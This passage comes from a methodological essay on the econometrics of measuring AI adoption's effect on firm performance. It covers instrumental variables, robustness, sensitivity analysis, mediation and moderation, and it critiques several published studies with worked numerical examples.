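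The advantage of this instrument is that a European firm's good year can hardly affect how many US firms use AI. But the US share depends on the traits used for matching. A European firm whose US counterparts have high adoption is likely to be innovative and well managed, and may be more productive for those reasons. Controlling for the traits reduces this problem, but the more completely the controls capture them, the less variation the instrument has left. Global shocks to a sector could also bias the estimate, because they can affect both US adoption and European firms' performance.

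A small productivity difference unrelated to AI could produce a 4 per cent estimate. Suppose a 10-point higher US adoption rate goes with a 5-point higher rate among the matched European firms, so that $\pi$ is 0.5. If those European firms were also 0.2 per cent more productive for reasons unrelated to AI, equation (16) would give 4 per cent even if AI had no effect.

The 4 per cent gain may not reflect AI alone, because the survey question covers "big data analytics and AI" together and some adopters may use only conventional data analysis. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker, which is different from getting more output from the same labour and capital.

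Shermatov and colleagues study medical-device companies, whose AI products are unusually reliably recorded because US regulators must clear each device before sale. They model research partnerships as leading to AI devices, and AI devices as affecting performance. They instrument for partnerships with the number of AI papers a firm publishes and its distance from the nearest AI research centre, and for devices with AI patent applications from two years earlier.

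A 1-point higher probability of introducing an AI device goes with an estimated 0.8 per cent higher labour productivity among firms with up to 500 employees, and 1.6 per cent among all firms. The estimate for large firms alone is not significant, and the results for profit margins are weaker.

A firm that publishes many AI papers probably employs good scientists, who could help it develop devices and raise its productivity without outside partners. Shermatov and colleagues reply that a paper does not by itself get a device cleared or earn revenue, so it matters only once collaboration turns the research into a product. This explains why the papers would have no direct effect on performance, but the scientists who wrote them could still have one.

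A firm's AI papers also predict its partnerships partly because of how the study measures partnerships. It uses the average number of outside institutions on a firm's AI papers and gives a firm with no AI papers a zero. Some of the first-stage F statistic of 186.8 for the full sample comes from this definition.

With two instruments for partnerships, researchers can use a Hansen test to check whether both imply the same effect. The instruments agree among small firms and among large firms, but not in the full sample ($p = 0.016$), and Shermatov and colleagues advise less confidence in the full-sample results. Even where the instruments agree, the test is weak, because distance barely predicts partnerships, so the estimate based on it is very imprecise. The productivity step has only one instrument, patents, so researchers cannot run the test there. Patents could raise productivity directly,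 for instance through licence fees.

The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. Taken literally, the full-sample coefficient of 1.617 on the logarithm of productivity means that a firm certain to introduce an AI device produces about five times as much per employee as an otherwise identical firm certain not to. Lasting differences between firms are a more believable explanation, and the study does not use firm fixed effects to remove them. The study's estimated gain per additional device also rises from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent when the three steps are estimated jointly instead of in sequence.

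### Why ten robustness tables are not ten confirmations

The robustness tests in a study usually share their data, AI score and omitted confounders, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. Yet studies often present these methods one after another and treat each positive coefficient as further confirmation. Ten tests that each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive would almost never all be wrong together if they were independent. But suppose AI has no effect, a shared confounder adds 0.5 to every estimate, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Nearly every estimate will then be positive and significant. Averaging ten of them reduces the random error but leaves the bias at 0.5.

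Lu and colleagues switch the outcome to Tobin's q, drop the pandemic years, add industry-by-year effects, use the following year's return and apply the instrument. The coefficient is positive every time. Adding industry-by-year effects barely changes it, from 1.624 to 1.627, which is good evidence that booms affecting a whole industry do not explain the result. But all five tests use the same index, so none of them removes the index's overlap with profitability, which could still explain the positive coefficients.

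Selective reporting makes agreement between tables even less informative. Researchers can choose among many lags, matching rules, control variables and instruments. The more combinations they try, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance, and they can leave out the tests that fail.

Selection for significant results can also exaggerate the size of an effect, especially with instruments, because instrumented estimates often have large standard errors. With a standard error of 0.869, a positive estimate must exceed about 1.70 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true effect were 0.5, about one attempt in twelve would exceed that threshold, and each of those estimates would be more than three times the true effect. Journals that favour significant results would then publish instrumented estimates larger than the ordinary ones, and authors might attribute the difference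 to measurement error.

The same selection could affect the literature as a whole. Castellacci describes firm-level estimates of AI's effect on productivity as positive but limited on average, with substantial differences between studies. If null results are harder to publish, the true average is lower than the published one.

As with the components of a composite index, researchers can name their main specification in advance and report every reasonable alternative.

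### How large a confounder would overturn the result

A sensitivity analysis calculates how much bias would have to remain to change the conclusion. The simplest version uses equation (12), where the bias is the confounder's effect on performance multiplied by how much the confounder rises with AI use. Suppose the estimated effect of adopting AI is a 0.9-point rise in return on assets, but adopters may also have replaced their old computer systems. If replacement was 30 percentage points more common among adopters, it would have to raise return on assets by 3 points to account for the whole result. If it was only 10 points more common, it would have to raise return on assets by 9 points, which is much less plausible.

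Observed controls can provide a benchmark for how strong an unobserved confounder would have to be to explain the whole AI coefficient. In Cao, Hao and colleagues' productivity study, adding controls reduced the coefficient from 0.073 to 0.046. An unobserved confounder would have to reduce it by a further 1.7 times that amount, approximately, to bring it to zero. This benchmark is rough, because controls can also shrink a coefficient by removing signal from a noisy AI score, and because unobserved confounders aren't necessarily weaker than observed ones.

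Cinelli and Hazlett proposed a more general measure in 2020, called the robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variation in both AI use and performance that a confounder would need to explain to reduce the coefficient to zero. It depends only on the t statistic (the coefficient divided by its textbook standard error) and the degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of rows minus the number of estimated coefficients:

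$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right), \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\text{degrees of freedom}}} \qquad (17)$$

A coefficient four standard errors from zero with 30,000 degrees of freedom has a robustness value of only 2.3 per cent, meaning that a confounder that explained 2.3 per cent of the residual variance in both AI adoption and firm performance could reduce it to zero. A confounder that explained 1.2 per cent of each could make the coefficient insignificant at the 5 per cent level. In a large panel, a result can therefore have a tiny p-value and still be vulnerable to a weak confounder.

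Lu and colleagues' main coefficient is 27 standard errors from zero. If their clustered standard error is close to the textbook one, the robustness value is about 19 per cent, meaning that a confounder would have to explain about 19 per cent of the variation left after the controls in both their index and return on equity to bring the coefficient to zero. Few ordinary confounders are that strong, but gross margin could well be stronger, because it is an ingredient of the index and a large influence on return on equity.

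## Testing a mediator: does AI work through the proposed channel?

Even an unbiased $\beta$ would not show how AI improves performance. Researchers therefore propose a mediator, such as innovation, and test it by estimating equations (2) and (3), where $a$ links AI to the mediator, $b$ links the mediator to performance, and $c$ is the coefficient on AI when the regression includes the mediator.

### The three-step procedure

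The psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny described the best-known mediation test in 1986. Applied to AI, it has three steps:

1. Regress performance on AI intensity. The coefficient $\beta$ should be significant.
2. Regress the mediator on AI intensity. The coefficient $a$ should be significant.
3. Regress performance on both. The coefficient $b$ should be significant, and the AI coefficient should fall from $\beta$ to $c$.

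If $c$ is no longer significant, researchers usually report "full mediation". If it is still significant but smaller than $\beta$, they report "partial mediation". Zhao, Lynch and Chen write in *Reconsidering Baron and Kenny* that authors use the procedure and reviewers request it almost reflexively, and that many research projects ended early because the data did not meet its criteria.

Some of those projects may have had a real channel, because the first step can fail even when the mediator matters. Suppose AI raises a firm's productivity by 2 per cent by helping it develop new products, but the disruption of installing the AI lowers productivity by 2 per cent. The total effect is zero, so the procedure stops at step one.

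Han et al. (2023), in *Total-effect Test May Erroneously Reject So-called "Full" or "Complete" Mediation*, extend this objection to cases where the mediator carries the whole effect. Suppose AI raises the mediator by 0.4 ($a$), the mediator raises performance by 0.4 ($b$), and there is no direct effect. If all three variables have a variance of 1, then in a sample of 100 firms the estimates of $a$ and $b$ are each typically about four standard errors from zero. The total effect is only 0.16, or about 1.6 standard errors, so step one would usually fail.

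### Testing the product

Many researchers instead test the product $ab$ directly. An approximate standard error, used in the Sobel test, is

$$SE(ab) \approx \sqrt{a^2\,SE(b)^2 + b^2\,SE(a)^2} \qquad (18)$$

The Sobel test treats the estimate of $ab$ as normally distributed, but the product of two noisy estimates is often skewed. Bootstrapping avoids this assumption. The researcher draws firms at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample has as many firms as the original, then estimates $a$ and $b$ again and multiplies them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the products form a confidence interval. Each draw should include all of a firm's years, because a firm's errors are correlated over time.

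Another method estimates the indirect effect as the fall in the AI coefficient, $\beta - c$. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021) compare this with the product method in *Equivalence of two least-squares estimators for indirect effects*. The two estimates are identical in the linear regressions here, with the same rows and controls, because $\beta = c + ab$, so reporting both adds no evidence.

None of these methods removes bias. A bootstrap interval shows how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, so if $b$ is biased, a larger panel only narrows the interval around a biased estimate.

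### What an indirect effect means

A causal definition compares what would happen to the same firm under different conditions. Let $M(1)$ be the number of patents a firm would file with AI, and $M(0)$ the number without it. Let $Y(1, M(0))$ be its performance if it used AI but filed only as many patents as it would have without AI. For a firm that would file 12 patents with AI and 10 without, the return on assets might be:

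| | 10 patents | 12 patents |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| With AI | 8.0% | 9.0% |

The total effect of AI is 3 points, from 6 to 9 per cent. It has two parts:

$$\underbrace{Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{total: }3} = \underbrace{Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))}_{\text{indirect: }1} + \underbrace{Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{direct: }2} \qquad (19)$$

Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, define the average direct and indirect effects in this way. They note that $Y(1, M(0))$ cannot be observed even in principle, because it combines AI use with the value the mediator would take without AI. Any estimate of an indirect effect therefore depends on assumptions about that outcome.

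The split can also depend on whether the extra patents are valued with or without AI. Without AI, the two extra patents add only 0.5 points, so it is equally valid to split the same 3 points into 0.5 indirect and 2.5 direct. The two splits differ because AI makes each patent more valuable. Equation (3) rules out this possibility because it has no term for AI multiplied by the mediator.

### Confounders of the mediator

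For $ab$ to measure the average indirect effect, the controls and fixed effects must account for every confounder of three relationships:

| Relationship | Example of a confounder |
|---|---|
| AI and performance | A new chief executive buys AI and cuts waste |
| AI and the mediator | A research grant pays for both AI and laboratory staff |
| The mediator and performance | A new head of research files more patents and improves existing products |

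Assigning AI to firms at random, or using a valid instrument for it, would deal with the first two rows but not the last, because firms would still decide how much to patent.

Blackwell and colleagues also require that AI not affect any confounder of the mediator and performance. AI might lead a firm to hire engineers, who file patents and also make its factories more efficient. The estimated effect of patents would then include some of the effect of the engineers' work in the factories. Adding the number of engineers to both equations is not a simple solution, because the estimate of AI's effect through patents would then leave out the patents filed as a result of that hiring.

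The mediator must also affect performance. A profitable firm can afford more research, so $b$ can be positive even if patents never raise profits.

### A channel that does not exist

A numerical example shows how much one confounder can bias the test. Suppose AI raises performance by 0.3 units and innovation by 0.5 units, but innovation has no effect on performance, so the whole effect of AI on performance is direct. An unmeasured factor unrelated to AI, such as the quality of the head of research, raises both innovation and performance by 0.6 units for each unit of the factor. The factor has a variance of 1, and so does innovation among firms with the same AI intensity.

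In a large sample, the coefficient on innovation is its covariance with performance, given AI, divided by its variance given AI:

$$\hat b = \frac{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 1}{1} = 0.36 \qquad (20)$$

| | Truth | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on innovation ($a$) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Effect of innovation on performance ($b$) | 0 | 0.36 |
| Indirect effect ($ab$) | 0 | 0.18 |
| Direct effect ($c$) | 0.30 | 0.12 |
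| Total effect ($\beta$) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share mediated | 0% | 60% |

The study would report that 60 per cent of AI's effect comes through innovation. Its estimate of the total effect would be correct, so the mistake would be hard to notice.

The regression underestimates the direct effect because it compares firms with and without AI that have the same level of innovation. The firm with AI got 0.5 units of its innovation from AI, so it probably has a weaker head of research than the other firm. On average, this unmeasured factor is 0.3 units lower in the firm with AI. This lowers the firm's performance by 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, so the regression estimates a direct effect of 0.12 instead of 0.30.

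A bootstrap would not reveal the problem. If the data had 10,000 independent rows, half of them with AI, and performance had a variance of 1 given AI, the 95 per cent interval for the indirect effect would run from about 0.16 to 0.20.

If the unmeasured factor raised performance by 1 unit instead of 0.6, $b$ would be 0.6, the indirect effect 0.3 and the direct effect zero. The study would report full mediation through a channel that transmits none of AI's effect. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026) explain in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* that checking whether the treatment coefficient disappears is generally not a valid test of full mediation when such confounders exist, even if treatment is random.

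The bias can also hide a real channel. A manager who favours long-term research over cutting costs might raise innovation and lower current profits, which would make $b$ too small.

The same data also fit the reverse account, in which AI raises performance and better performance funds innovation. If the variance of performance given AI is 1, regressing innovation on AI and performance gives a coefficient of 0.36 on performance. The indirect effect is 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.11, so performance would appear to account for 22 per cent of AI's effect on innovation. Both accounts fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as the order of events.

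Firm effects would not remove this confounder if the firm hired a better head of research during the panel. In their productivity study, Cao, Hao and colleagues attributed 22 per cent of AI's effect to patent applications. Their study has no firm effects, so even a permanent difference in the quality of firms' research departments could have produced some of that figure.

### An assumption that few studies state

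In equations (2) and (3), the unmeasured factor is part of both error terms, $\varepsilon^M_{it}$ and $\varepsilon^Y_{it}$, so the errors are correlated. Their correlation is 0.36 in the numerical example, but a standard mediation analysis assumes it is zero.

Lennox and Payne-Mann (2023), in *Losing our way?*, reviewed 193 papers in five leading accounting journals from 1995 to 2022 that used path analysis, a general name for estimating such chains of equations. At least 144 of the papers assumed that errors were uncorrelated, but only four said so, and only two acknowledged that this means assuming there is no confounding. About three-quarters of the 144 still drew causal conclusions.

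If the errors are uncorrelated, path analysis gives the same coefficients as ordinary regressions, so a path diagram with arrows from AI to innovation to performance adds no evidence for a channel. Only two of the 174 papers with such a diagram showed the error terms.

Experiments had the same weakness. Of the 138 experimental papers in the survey, only one manipulated the mediator. In 106 of the others, participants reported the mediator in a questionnaire after the researchers had measured the outcome, so the outcome could have influenced their answers.

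The survey covers accounting research rather than AI adoption, but the studies of listed firms use the same kind of equations, and neither AI nor the mediator is randomly assigned in them. *Inference Problems with Hierarchical Multiple Regression-Based Tests of Mediating Effects* (2004) describes Baron and Kenny's procedure as "of virtually no value" for supporting a claim of mediation with such data.

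Lennox and Payne-Mann recommend that researchers who assume uncorrelated errors say so and explain why the assumption is reasonable. For innovation and productivity, researchers would have to explain why nothing outside the regression affects both. Alternatively, they could find an instrument for innovation itself.

### Estimating only AI's effect on the mediator

Because $b$ is so hard to estimate, some researchers estimate only $\beta$ and $a$. They show that AI raises both performance and the mediator, then rely on theory or earlier studies for the link between the two. This two-step approach avoids the biased regression in step three of Baron and Kenny's procedure.

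Blackwell and colleagues call the second step an "intermediate outcome test". They reviewed 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals in 2022 and 2023, of which 161 tested a causal mechanism. About 40 per cent of the 161 used an intermediate outcome test, and 10 per cent used formal mediation analysis.

They also prove that an effect on the mediator cannot by itself establish a channel, even in an experiment that assigns the treatment at random. One reason is that the firms whose mediator responds to AI may not be the firms that benefit from the mediator. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of firm:

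| | Extra patents due to AI | Effect of each patent on performance | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firms | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug firms | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The true indirect effect is zero at every firm, but multiplying AI's average effect on patents by patents' average effect on performance gives 0.5. If each patent slightly lowered software firms' performance, for instance because of legal fees, the average indirect effect would be negative, even though AI would still raise patents on average and patents would still raise performance on average.

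The proof applies when the treatment, mediator and outcome are all yes-or-no variables. Blackwell and colleagues calculate the range of indirect effects consistent with the data. This range is never enough to tell whether the indirect effect is positive or negative, even if researchers assume that the mediator has a positive average effect on the outcome.

Citing earlier research leaves the same gap. Even if studies have established that patents raise productivity on average, the argument depends on the value of the additional patents that AI causes. These may be worth much less than a typical patent, because AI could mainly help firms write more applications for minor inventions.

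A null result in the second step does not rule out a channel either. AI might raise innovation at firms that use it for research and lower innovation at firms that use it to replace researchers. The average effect on innovation could then be zero even if AI improved the first group's performance by raising its innovation.

Researchers can rule out this possibility by assuming monotonicity, which here means that AI never lowers the mediator at any firm. An average effect of zero then means that AI did not change the mediator at any firm, so the mediator cannot be a channel. Blackwell and colleagues stress that the assumption is strong and that no study design can guarantee it. They suggest looking for groups in which the treatment moves the mediator in the opposite direction, since finding one would contradict the assumption.

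### Does the channel explain the whole effect?

Kwon and Roth (2026), in *Testing Mechanisms*, developed a test for the narrower question of whether a treatment affects an outcome only through the proposed mediator. If AI affects performance only through the mediator, it cannot change the performance of a firm whose mediator it leaves unchanged.

Suppose a government gives AI to half of a group of firms by lottery, and the proposed mediator is whether a firm files any patents:

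| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files a patent | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Files a patent and is highly productive | 15% | 35% | 20 points |

If AI never stops a firm from filing patents, it caused 10 per cent of firms to start filing. Even if all of them are highly productive, they account for only 10 of the 20 points in the bottom row. The other 10 points must come from the 40 per cent of firms that would have filed anyway. AI therefore made at least a quarter of those firms highly productive without changing whether they filed.

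This reasoning holds even if patenting firms differ from other firms in unmeasured ways, because it never compares the two groups. But the test requires a yes-or-no treatment that is as good as randomly assigned, although Kwon and Roth extend the method to some non-experimental designs. The mediator must also have a limited number of possible values. Researchers usually need to restrict how the treatment can move the mediator as well. The main example is monotonicity, which means that the treatment moves the mediator in only one direction, but they can relax this to let some firms move the other way.

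Kwon and Roth apply the test to an experiment in Saudi Arabia that told men how many other men supported women working outside the home. The men were then more likely to sign their wives up for a job-search service, and their wives later applied for more jobs. The test rejects the hypothesis that signing up for the service explains the whole effect. Among women whose husbands would not have signed them up with or without the information, it led at least 11 per cent to apply for jobs.

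Rejection means that the treatment also works in some other way, though the proposed mediator may still contribute. If the test does not reject, the data are consistent with the mediator being the only channel but do not prove it. In a second application, to therapy for new mothers, Kwon and Roth could reject each of two proposed mediators as the only channel, but could not reject that the therapy works only through the two together. They point out that other channels may still exist.

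The test can also reject because the mediator is defined too coarsely. In the patent example, AI might lead firms that already file patents to file more. The test would then reject even if innovation were the only channel, because "files any patents" doesn't capture the increase.

Huber and colleagues' test allows continuous mediators and does not require monotonicity. It checks whether treatment and outcome are unrelated after adjusting for the mediator and the controls. With a random treatment, this jointly tests the hypotheses that the mediator carries the whole effect and that it is unconfounded. A rejection shows that at least one hypothesis is false, but not which one. When the treatment is not random, as in a panel of listed firms, the test can still check for full mediation, but not whether researchers can correctly estimate the effect through each channel.

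A study that reports partial mediation gets little help from either test, because neither estimates how much of AI's effect a partial channel carries.

### Green innovation and the productivity of Chinese firms

Jian and colleagues report that "green financial innovation" is a significant channel from AI to productivity, which they measure as the logarithm of total factor productivity. They use 68,903 firm-years, include firm and year effects, and cluster standard errors by firm.

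The paper describes AI intensity as a continuous score between 0 and 1, built from AI jobs, investment, patents and text. But the score has a mean of 0.3643 and a standard deviation of 0.4812, the largest possible for a variable between 0 and 1 with that mean. This can happen only if every value is 0 or 1, so the regressions seem to use a yes-or-no measure of AI adoption.

The paper also defines the mediator inconsistently, as the logarithm of the number of green patents in one place and as the efficiency of research on green technology in another. Neither definition has much to do with finance. The efficiency measure seems more likely, because the mediator's values run from 0.13 to just under 1, and the logarithm of a patent count, or of one plus the count, cannot equal 0.13.

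| | Coefficient | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| AI's association with productivity ($\beta$) | 0.1036 | 15.2 |
| AI's association with green innovation ($a$) | 0.0017 | 3.0 |
| Green innovation's association with productivity ($b$) | 0.0205 | 4.2 |
| AI's association with productivity, given green innovation ($c$) | 0.1036 | 15.2 |

Adding the mediator leaves the AI coefficient unchanged to four decimal places, although every coefficient is highly significant. Jian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the results confirm the channel, and they recommend more government support for green financial innovation.

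They do not report the product $ab$, which is 0.0017 × 0.0205, or about 0.000035. Its standard error, from equation (18), is about 0.000014, so it is also statistically significant, but it is only about 0.03 per cent of the AI coefficient. The estimates associate AI adoption with about 11 per cent higher productivity, and green innovation accounts for about 0.0035 percentage points of that. Jian and colleagues also report that green innovation is a channel from AI to regional productivity, but by the same calculation it accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the association.

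Even this small indirect effect could be spurious. If the clustered standard error of $b$ is close to the textbook one, a correlation of about 0.02 between the errors in the two equations would produce the reported $b$ even if green innovation had no effect on productivity. Better management could easily create a correlation that small by improving both research and production.

The evidence that the channel is small is stronger than the evidence that it exists, because the evidence for its small size depends mainly on $a$, the estimated effect of AI on green innovation. For green innovation to account for even a tenth of AI's estimated effect on productivity, $b$, the effect of green innovation on productivity, would have to be about 6. A one-standard-deviation rise in green innovation (0.22) would then almost quadruple a firm's productivity, which is implausible. This argument would fail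 if a confounder hid a much larger effect of AI on green innovation, or if AI strongly raised green innovation at some firms and lowered it at others.

AI may have had no effect on productivity for a mediator to explain. The estimated differences between adopters and other firms are 0.16, 0.11 and 0.11 before adoption, and 0.10, 0.08 and 0.09 in the three periods after the adoption period. Jian and colleagues describe the pre-adoption differences as close to zero, but they are statistically insignificant only because their standard errors are more than ten times larger than the later ones. The estimates provide no evidence that adopters' productivity advantage grew when they adopted AI.

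### When a mediation result is still informative

A mediation result can rule out a large role for a channel, as in Jian and colleagues' study. Readers can check this by dividing the total effect by $a$, which gives the value of $b$ at which the channel would explain the whole effect. If that value is implausibly large and AI is unlikely to move the mediator in opposite directions at different firms, the channel explains at most a small part of the effect.

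A positive result is more convincing when the evidence about $b$ comes from a separate source. Suppose a company thinks its AI assistant improves customer satisfaction by speeding up replies. It could give the assistant to randomly chosen staff to measure the effect on speed, and separately delay some replies at random to measure the effect of speed on satisfaction. Multiplying the two effects estimates how much the assistant improves satisfaction through speed. This still assumes that a faster reply is worth the same to customers whether or not AI helped write it, and that the customers whose replies AI speeds up most care about speed as much as other customers do.

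When a separate experiment is impossible, researchers can report how strongly the errors in the two equations would have to be correlated to remove the indirect effect. In the example of the nonexistent channel, that correlation is 0.36. Whether a correlation that large is plausible depends on what the regression leaves out. It may be unlikely if the study already measures the quality of research management well. But if the only controls are size, age and debt, the 60 per cent figure is not convincing evidence that AI works through innovation.

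## Testing a moderator: when is AI's effect said to be larger?

Studies of listed firms often report that AI helps some firms, such as those with better managers, more than others. Equation (4) tests such a claim with $\delta$, the coefficient on the interaction term. This coefficient measures how much AI's estimated effect changes when the moderator rises by one unit.

### Calculating the effect at a chosen value

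Suppose a researcher scores management from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) and measures performance by return on assets. The coefficient on AI alone, $\beta_0$, is −1, and $\delta$ is 0.5. AI's estimated effect at a management score of $W$ is then $-1 + 0.5W$, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat\beta_0 + \hat\delta W) = \mathrm{var}(\hat\beta_0) + W^2\,\mathrm{var}(\hat\delta) + 2W\,\mathrm{cov}(\hat\beta_0,\hat\delta) \qquad (21)$$

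With standard errors of 0.65 for $\beta_0$ and 0.20 for $\delta$, and a covariance of −0.12, the results are:

| Management score | Estimated effect of AI (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.47 |

The coefficient of −1 applies to a firm with a management score of zero, which the scale doesn't allow, so it doesn't show that AI does harm. If the researcher subtracts the average score of 3 from every firm's score before multiplying, the coefficient on AI alone becomes 0.5, and the model's predictions stay the same. When the moderator is a yes-or-no variable, like Yu and colleagues' indicator for technology firms, $\beta_0$ is the effect for the group coded as zero.

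Papers rarely print the covariance, so readers usually can't calculate these standard errors and need the authors to report the effect at several values of the moderator.

### Two readings of an interaction

*A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (Liu, Liu and Xu, 2025) distinguishes "effect modification", where a treatment's effect differs between groups, from "causal moderation", where changing the moderator would change the effect. For example, Cao, Hao and colleagues estimated a slightly smaller effect of AI at firms with older leaders. This could be because such firms tend to be in industries where AI is less useful, in which case appointing younger leaders would not increase AI's effect.

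An investor who wants to know which firms gain most from AI needs only the first reading, which requires a valid estimate of AI's effect in each group, or at least the same bias in each. A government that plans to subsidise management training needs the second reading, which also requires that firms with good and bad managers would benefit equally from AI if their management were the same. An experiment could assign both AI and management training at random, but researchers using company accounts have to argue that nothing else about well-managed firms makes AI more useful to them.

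### When the bias differs between groups

Even the first reading fails if AI's coefficient is more biased in one group than in another. Equation (12) gave the bias from a confounder as $\theta\pi$, its effect on performance multiplied by how much it rises with AI use. For private firms ($P$) and state-owned firms ($S$), the estimated difference is therefore

$$\hat\beta_P - \hat\beta_S = (\beta_P - \beta_S) + (\theta_P\pi_P - \theta_S\pi_S) \qquad (22)$$

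Suppose AI has no effect at any firm. In the earlier example, the AI coefficient was 0.6 points too high because some adopters were also replacing old computer systems. If this happens only at private firms, because state-owned firms replace their systems on a government timetable, the estimated effect of AI on returns will be 0.6 points at private firms and zero at state-owned ones.

Errors in the AI score can also make AI's estimated effect differ between groups of firms when the true effect is the same. If AI adds 1 point everywhere, but the score has a reliability of 0.8 in one industry and 0.4 in another, the estimated effects are 0.8 and 0.4 points.

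A less obvious problem is that Equation (4) gives control variables such as firm size the same coefficient at private and state-owned firms. If size matters more for profits at private firms, that coefficient controls for it too little there and too much at state-owned firms, and the interaction term can pick up the difference. Feigenberg, Ost and Qureshi, in *Omitted Variable Bias in Interacted Models*, replicated 205 estimates from 17 papers in the *American Economic Review* and showed that leaving out interactions between the moderator and the controls matters in practice.

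The remedy is to multiply the moderator by the controls too. For a yes-or-no moderator, this gives the same difference in AI's effect between the two groups as running a separate regression for each, as Li and Liu point out in *Moderating Effect in the Research on Social Stratification*. But the extra terms can make the estimates unstable, according to Blackwell and Olson in *Reducing Model Misspecification and Bias in the Estimation of Interactions*.

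### Money or logarithms

Whether there is an interaction at all can depend on the units. Suppose AI raises revenue by 5 per cent at every firm:

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue without AI | 100 | 10 |
| Revenue with AI | 105 | 10.5 |
| Gain in money | 5 | 0.5 |
| Gain in logarithms | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The estimated effect of AI is ten times as large for large firms when the regression uses revenue in money, but the same for large and small firms when it uses the logarithm of revenue. If the large firm gained 4 instead of 5, its gain would still be larger than the small firm's in money but smaller in logarithms, so $\delta$ would be positive in the first regression and negative in the second.

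A money scale suits estimates of AI's contribution to total output, and a logarithmic scale suits comparisons of how fast firms grow. But the claim that "AI helps large firms more" means little unless the reader knows which scale the study used. Babina et al. and Aldasoro et al. both found that larger firms gain most, but they measured gains as growth rates or percentages, so this arithmetic does not explain their results.

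### Straight lines and missing firms

Equation (4) assumes that AI's effect changes by the same amount with each step of the moderator. Suppose AI adds 2 points to returns at firms with average management and nothing at firms with very good or very bad management. If the two extremes are equally common, $\delta$ is about zero and the study reports no moderation.

The regression also gives an estimate for every value of the moderator, even where there is little evidence. Liu and colleagues require enough observations near the chosen value, and enough variation in the treatment among them. If every firm with a management score of 5 used AI throughout the panel, the data could not show how such firms perform without it. The estimate of 1.5 points in the first table would then come only from extending the line fitted to firms with other scores.

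A simple check for both problems is to divide the firms into thirds by the moderator and estimate AI's effect separately in each. A chart of the moderator's distribution among AI users and non-users shows the values at which there are too few of either group for a reliable comparison.

### Fixed effects do not isolate changes within firms

Firm fixed effects normally leave only each firm's movements around its own average, but this is not true of an interaction term. Let $\bar A_i$ and $\bar W_i$ be a firm's averages, and $a_{it}$ and $w_{it}$ its yearly departures from them. Subtracting the firm's average from the product leaves

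$$A_{it}W_{it} - \overline{(AW)}_i = \bar W_i a_{it} + \bar A_i w_{it} + \left(a_{it}w_{it} - \overline{(aw)}_i\right) \qquad (23)$$

The first two terms still contain the firm's average levels, so differences between firms influence $\delta$. Suppose AI adds 2 points to returns at drug makers and 1 point at retailers, for reasons unrelated to management. If drug makers have an average management score of 4 and retailers 2, and the scores barely change over time, $\delta$ is about 0.5, even though better management at any one firm would not change what it gains from AI.

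Giesselmann and Schmidt-Catran (2022), in *Interactions in Fixed Effects Regression Models*, confirm this kind of bias in simulations. To address it, they subtract each firm's averages from both variables before multiplying them, then subtract the firm's average of the product. This keeps only the last term of equation (23), which shows whether AI's effect on a firm's performance is larger in years when its management is better than usual. The estimate is less precise, and it needs at least three years of data because with only two, the product of the deviations from the firm's averages is the same in both years, and subtracting its average leaves zero.

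Muris and Wacker (2022), in *Estimating Interaction Effects with Panel Data*, propose estimating a separate effect for each unit, then relating these effects to the moderator. The usual regression gives more weight to units whose treatment varies a lot, and the effect in those units may be unusual. In an example on alcohol taxes and traffic deaths in 48 US states, the two methods led to different conclusions for three of four moderators. Their method is harder to apply to AI scores because no effect can be estimated for a firm whose score never changes.

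### Moderators that AI itself changes

A moderator should be fixed before firms adopt AI. Otherwise, as Li and Liu warn, the regression can produce a false moderation effect. Suppose a lottery gives AI to half of a group of firms, and AI raises the return of any firm that gets it by exactly 1 percentage point. Half of the firms are strong and would earn 6 per cent without AI, and the other half are weak and would earn 2 per cent. Strong firms always have skilled staff. Weak firms have skilled staff only if AI prompts them to train people, which happens at half of the weak firms that win the lottery.

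| Return on assets | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with skilled staff | 6.0% | 5.7% | −0.3 |
| Firms without skilled staff | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |

AI seems to hurt firms with skilled staff, but only because some weak firms have joined that group. Measuring skills before the lottery would give a difference of 1 point in both groups. *The art of the successful dance* uses market power as a moderator, but successful use of AI could itself increase market power.

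### Comparing subgroups

Many papers run the regression separately for two groups and conclude that AI matters more in the group where its coefficient is significant. Suppose the coefficient is 0.5 at large firms and 0.3 at small firms, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the large-firm coefficient is significant, but the difference between the two is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.28, which does not show that the groups differ.

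A difference in AI's effect between two groups of firms is also harder to detect than the average effect. If the groups are equal in size, the difference has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting a difference half as large as the average effect takes about sixteen times as many firms as detecting the average effect itself.

Researchers can split firms by size, age, ownership, region, industry, debt and much else, and trying many groups makes chance findings likely, just as testing many components of an index does. A continuous moderator has the same problem if researchers search its range for values where the effect is significant. Liu and colleagues recommend wider confidence bands that cover the whole range at once.

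### An inverted U in Chinese manufacturing

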